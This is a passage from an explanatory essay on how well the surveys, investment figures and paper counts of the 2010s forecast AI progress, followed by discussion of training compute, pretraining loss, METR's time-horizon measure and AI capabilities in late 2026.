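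| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so in 2022 and 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | about 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek outscored them in 2025 |

The near-term forecasts were quite good, off by at most about three years for tasks on a computer. The forecast for laundry was too early, and the one for mathematics was 25 years too late. Respondents also did not expect AI to prove publishable theorems routinely until about 2060. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI model solved "NS" in 2026. This is the usual abbreviation for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. One result does not show that AI can prove such theorems routinely, but the forecast was evidently decades too late.

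The long-range answers depended heavily on the question's wording. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, but put the automation of all human jobs 120 years away. The two outcomes are nearly the same, so the 75-year gap suggests that respondents did not base their answers on a firm model of progress.

Their answers also hardly changed during the decade's fastest growth. A survey from late 2019, reported by Horowitz (2022) in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI at 2060, compared with 2061 in a 2016 survey. The definitions differed somewhat, and the later respondents expected several near-term milestones sooner. But corporate investment had tripled between the two surveys, and systems had passed the human baselines on SQuAD and GLUE. The date moved substantially only after ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of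 AI Authors on the Future of AI*, based on a 2023 survey, put it at 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year.

A third survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. There is no agreed way to measure that share, so the forecast for 2023 cannot be scored.

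### Extending the investment curve

A simple test of the investment series is to assume that the growth of the 2010s continued. Corporate investment rose by 38.6% a year from 2013 to 2019 in the 2026 edition of the AI Index, so the projection for a year n years after 2019 is:

Projected investment = $103.3 billion × 1.386ⁿ

The projection gives $381 billion for 2023 and $731 billion for 2025. The recorded totals were $201 billion and $581.7 billion, so the projection was 89% too high for 2023 but only 26% too high for 2025. Actual growth averaged 33% a year between 2019 and 2025, not far below the earlier rate, but it was 18% a year up to 2023 and 70% a year afterwards.

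The result also depends on which years the growth rate comes from.

| Years used for the growth rate | Annual rate | Projection for 2023, $ billion | Projection for 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 32% | 316 | 554 |
| 2013–2019 | 39% | 381 | 731 |
| 2016–2019 | 45% | 458 | 965 |
| 2013–2020 | 48% | 712 | 1,550 |
| Recorded | | 201 | 581.7 |

The slow early rate gives a projection within 5% of the recorded figure for 2025, but nobody had a good reason to prefer that rate in 2019. Adding just 2020 to the data more than doubles the projection for 2025, because the last row starts from that year's unusually high total.

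A forecaster at the time did not have these figures. In the 2021 edition, investment grew from $12.8 billion in 2015 to $48.9 billion in 2019. At that rate, it would have reached $187 billion in 2023, which is close to the actual $201 billion only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The forecast overestimated growth, but it started from too low a level because the 2021 edition counted only about half as much investment as later editions did for the same years.

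The figures of the time also understated short-term growth. The 2021 edition reported that private investment grew by only 5.7% in 2019 and 9.3% in 2020, while the 2026 edition gives 35% and 27% for the same years. Most of the apparent slowdown therefore came from incomplete data. Investors had seemed to be losing interest by 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, and much stronger language models followed.

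Even perfect data would have been a poor guide to timing. Venture capital for AI fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, while OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Total corporate investment nearly tripled over the next two years. Investors mostly reacted to new AI abilities during these years, though their money also paid for the computers used for the next models.

### Slower growth in papers

The number of AI papers in OpenAlex grew by 6.3% in 2024, less than the 8.8% average since 2013, while AI systems were improving very quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length of software task that a model had an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

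Growth in papers may have slowed because companies were keeping more of their research secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it did not disclose the model's size, design, training data or compute, citing competition among other reasons. Secrecy is still common. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers examine internal evidence but redacted most of the evidence those researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

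But secrecy can explain only a small part of the slowdown. Companies accounted for about 8% of AI papers in 2022. For companies alone to reduce total growth from 8.8% to 6.3%, they would have had to publish nearly 30% fewer papers than expected in one year. The few laboratories that build the most advanced models publish only a fraction of all company papers. Delays in recording papers are another possible cause of the slowdown.

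Secrecy makes the number of AI publications a less useful measure of progress. If a laboratory decides not to publish an important method, the total falls by only one paper out of roughly 258,000, but anyone using papers to follow progress misses the method.

### Early signs that the totals missed

Changes in the topics of AI papers were more informative about what followed than the total number of papers. According to Shoham and colleagues, machine learning and probabilistic reasoning made up 28% of AI papers in Scopus in 2010 and 56% in 2017. Researchers were moving towards the methods behind the later advances well before large language models appeared.

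The most specific early sign came from language benchmarks, where scores rose abruptly in 2018 and 2019 thanks to BERT and similar models. ImageNet scores were already close to their ceiling, so an average over all fields would have hidden the change. But even someone who noticed it would have struggled to predict a system that writes essays and computer programs, because the GLUE and SQuAD benchmarks mostly required models to choose an answer or mark one in a text.

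Investors, meanwhile, had favoured self-driving vehicles, so the breakdown by sector gave little hint that language models would lead the next decade.

Perhaps the most useful evidence came from outside the three series, just after the decade ended. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well language models of different sizes predicted text. The models' average error, or loss, fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Before paying for a much larger model, developers therefore had a reason to expect it to be better.

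### Training compute and pretraining loss

Forecasters now pay more attention to training compute than to venture capital or paper counts. If training compute had doubled every six months from AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2012, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁵ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 20 times that much. The error is large, but small compared with the actual billionfold increase since AlexNet. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months would have given a figure tens of thousands of times too high.

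Compute is still an input, however. Pretraining loss is closer to an output, because it measures how well a model predicts text after the first and longest stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The loss depends only on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

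Loss = average of −ln p over all tokens in the text

If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. A lower loss is better. Unlike accuracy on a multiple-choice test, the loss keeps falling as the model gives higher probabilities to the right answers.

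Companies seldom publish their models' pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed the loss as a shared measure for safety standards, even though publishing it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of 17% a year in the second.

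According to gw, this acceleration could reflect two years of ordinary research taking effect at once, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during that time. This seems plausible, and data from one company cannot rule it out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions concerns that the measurement itself produced the curve's shape, for example because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, but he doubts this is the cause.

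Pretraining loss would have been a bad guide to AI's abilities between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models from that period, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In METR's tests, GPT-4o succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about five minutes, and o3 did so on tasks that take them about two hours.

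Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which models practise on problems and learn from the results. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not reflect this stage. He published Anthropic's loss curve in the same paper.

The loss and the capability scores have changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of models trained to reason before answering. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no change. nostalgebraist adds in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Epoch's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 only because of OpenAI's models, and that the scores of Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025.

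The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss changed pace but the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. A model that predicts single tokens better may not benefit equally from working through a problem in many steps.

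### The length of tasks

METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to interpret than loss. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first complete a set of software tasks to establish how long each one takes. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and H is two hours, the model has a 50% chance on two-hour tasks and an 80% chance on half-hour ones. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

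METR's time horizon for AI models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. This series can't show whether the trends of the 2010s predicted what followed, because METR introduced it only in 2025 and its earliest model, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Forecasters adopted it after seeing how smooth the trend was, which makes it look better than measures chosen in advance.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a fairer test, a forecast that Cotra made in January 2026. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and guessed 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already considered her forecast much too low.

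As with investment, the forecast depends heavily on which years are used. METR's doubling time is 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from five hours in mid-January 2026, these rates give about 17, 32 and 77 hours by the end of the year.

The measurements have also become uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test has become saturated, much like the benchmarks of the 2010s.

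Doubling the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which may be one reason the horizon grew so quickly.

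Ramez Naam makes a more fundamental objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares estimates based on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the scale implied that the best models would succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

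METR's measurements could still be right despite such a large gap, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR says models do worse on messier tasks. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

### What AI can do in late 2026

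The best AI models can now complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are also improving fast and becoming harder to measure. For this reason, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update that month.

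Models are weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This unevenness is not surprising, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but nobody could have predicted it from the trends of the 2010s. Pretraining loss has tended to fall as models became more capable, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.
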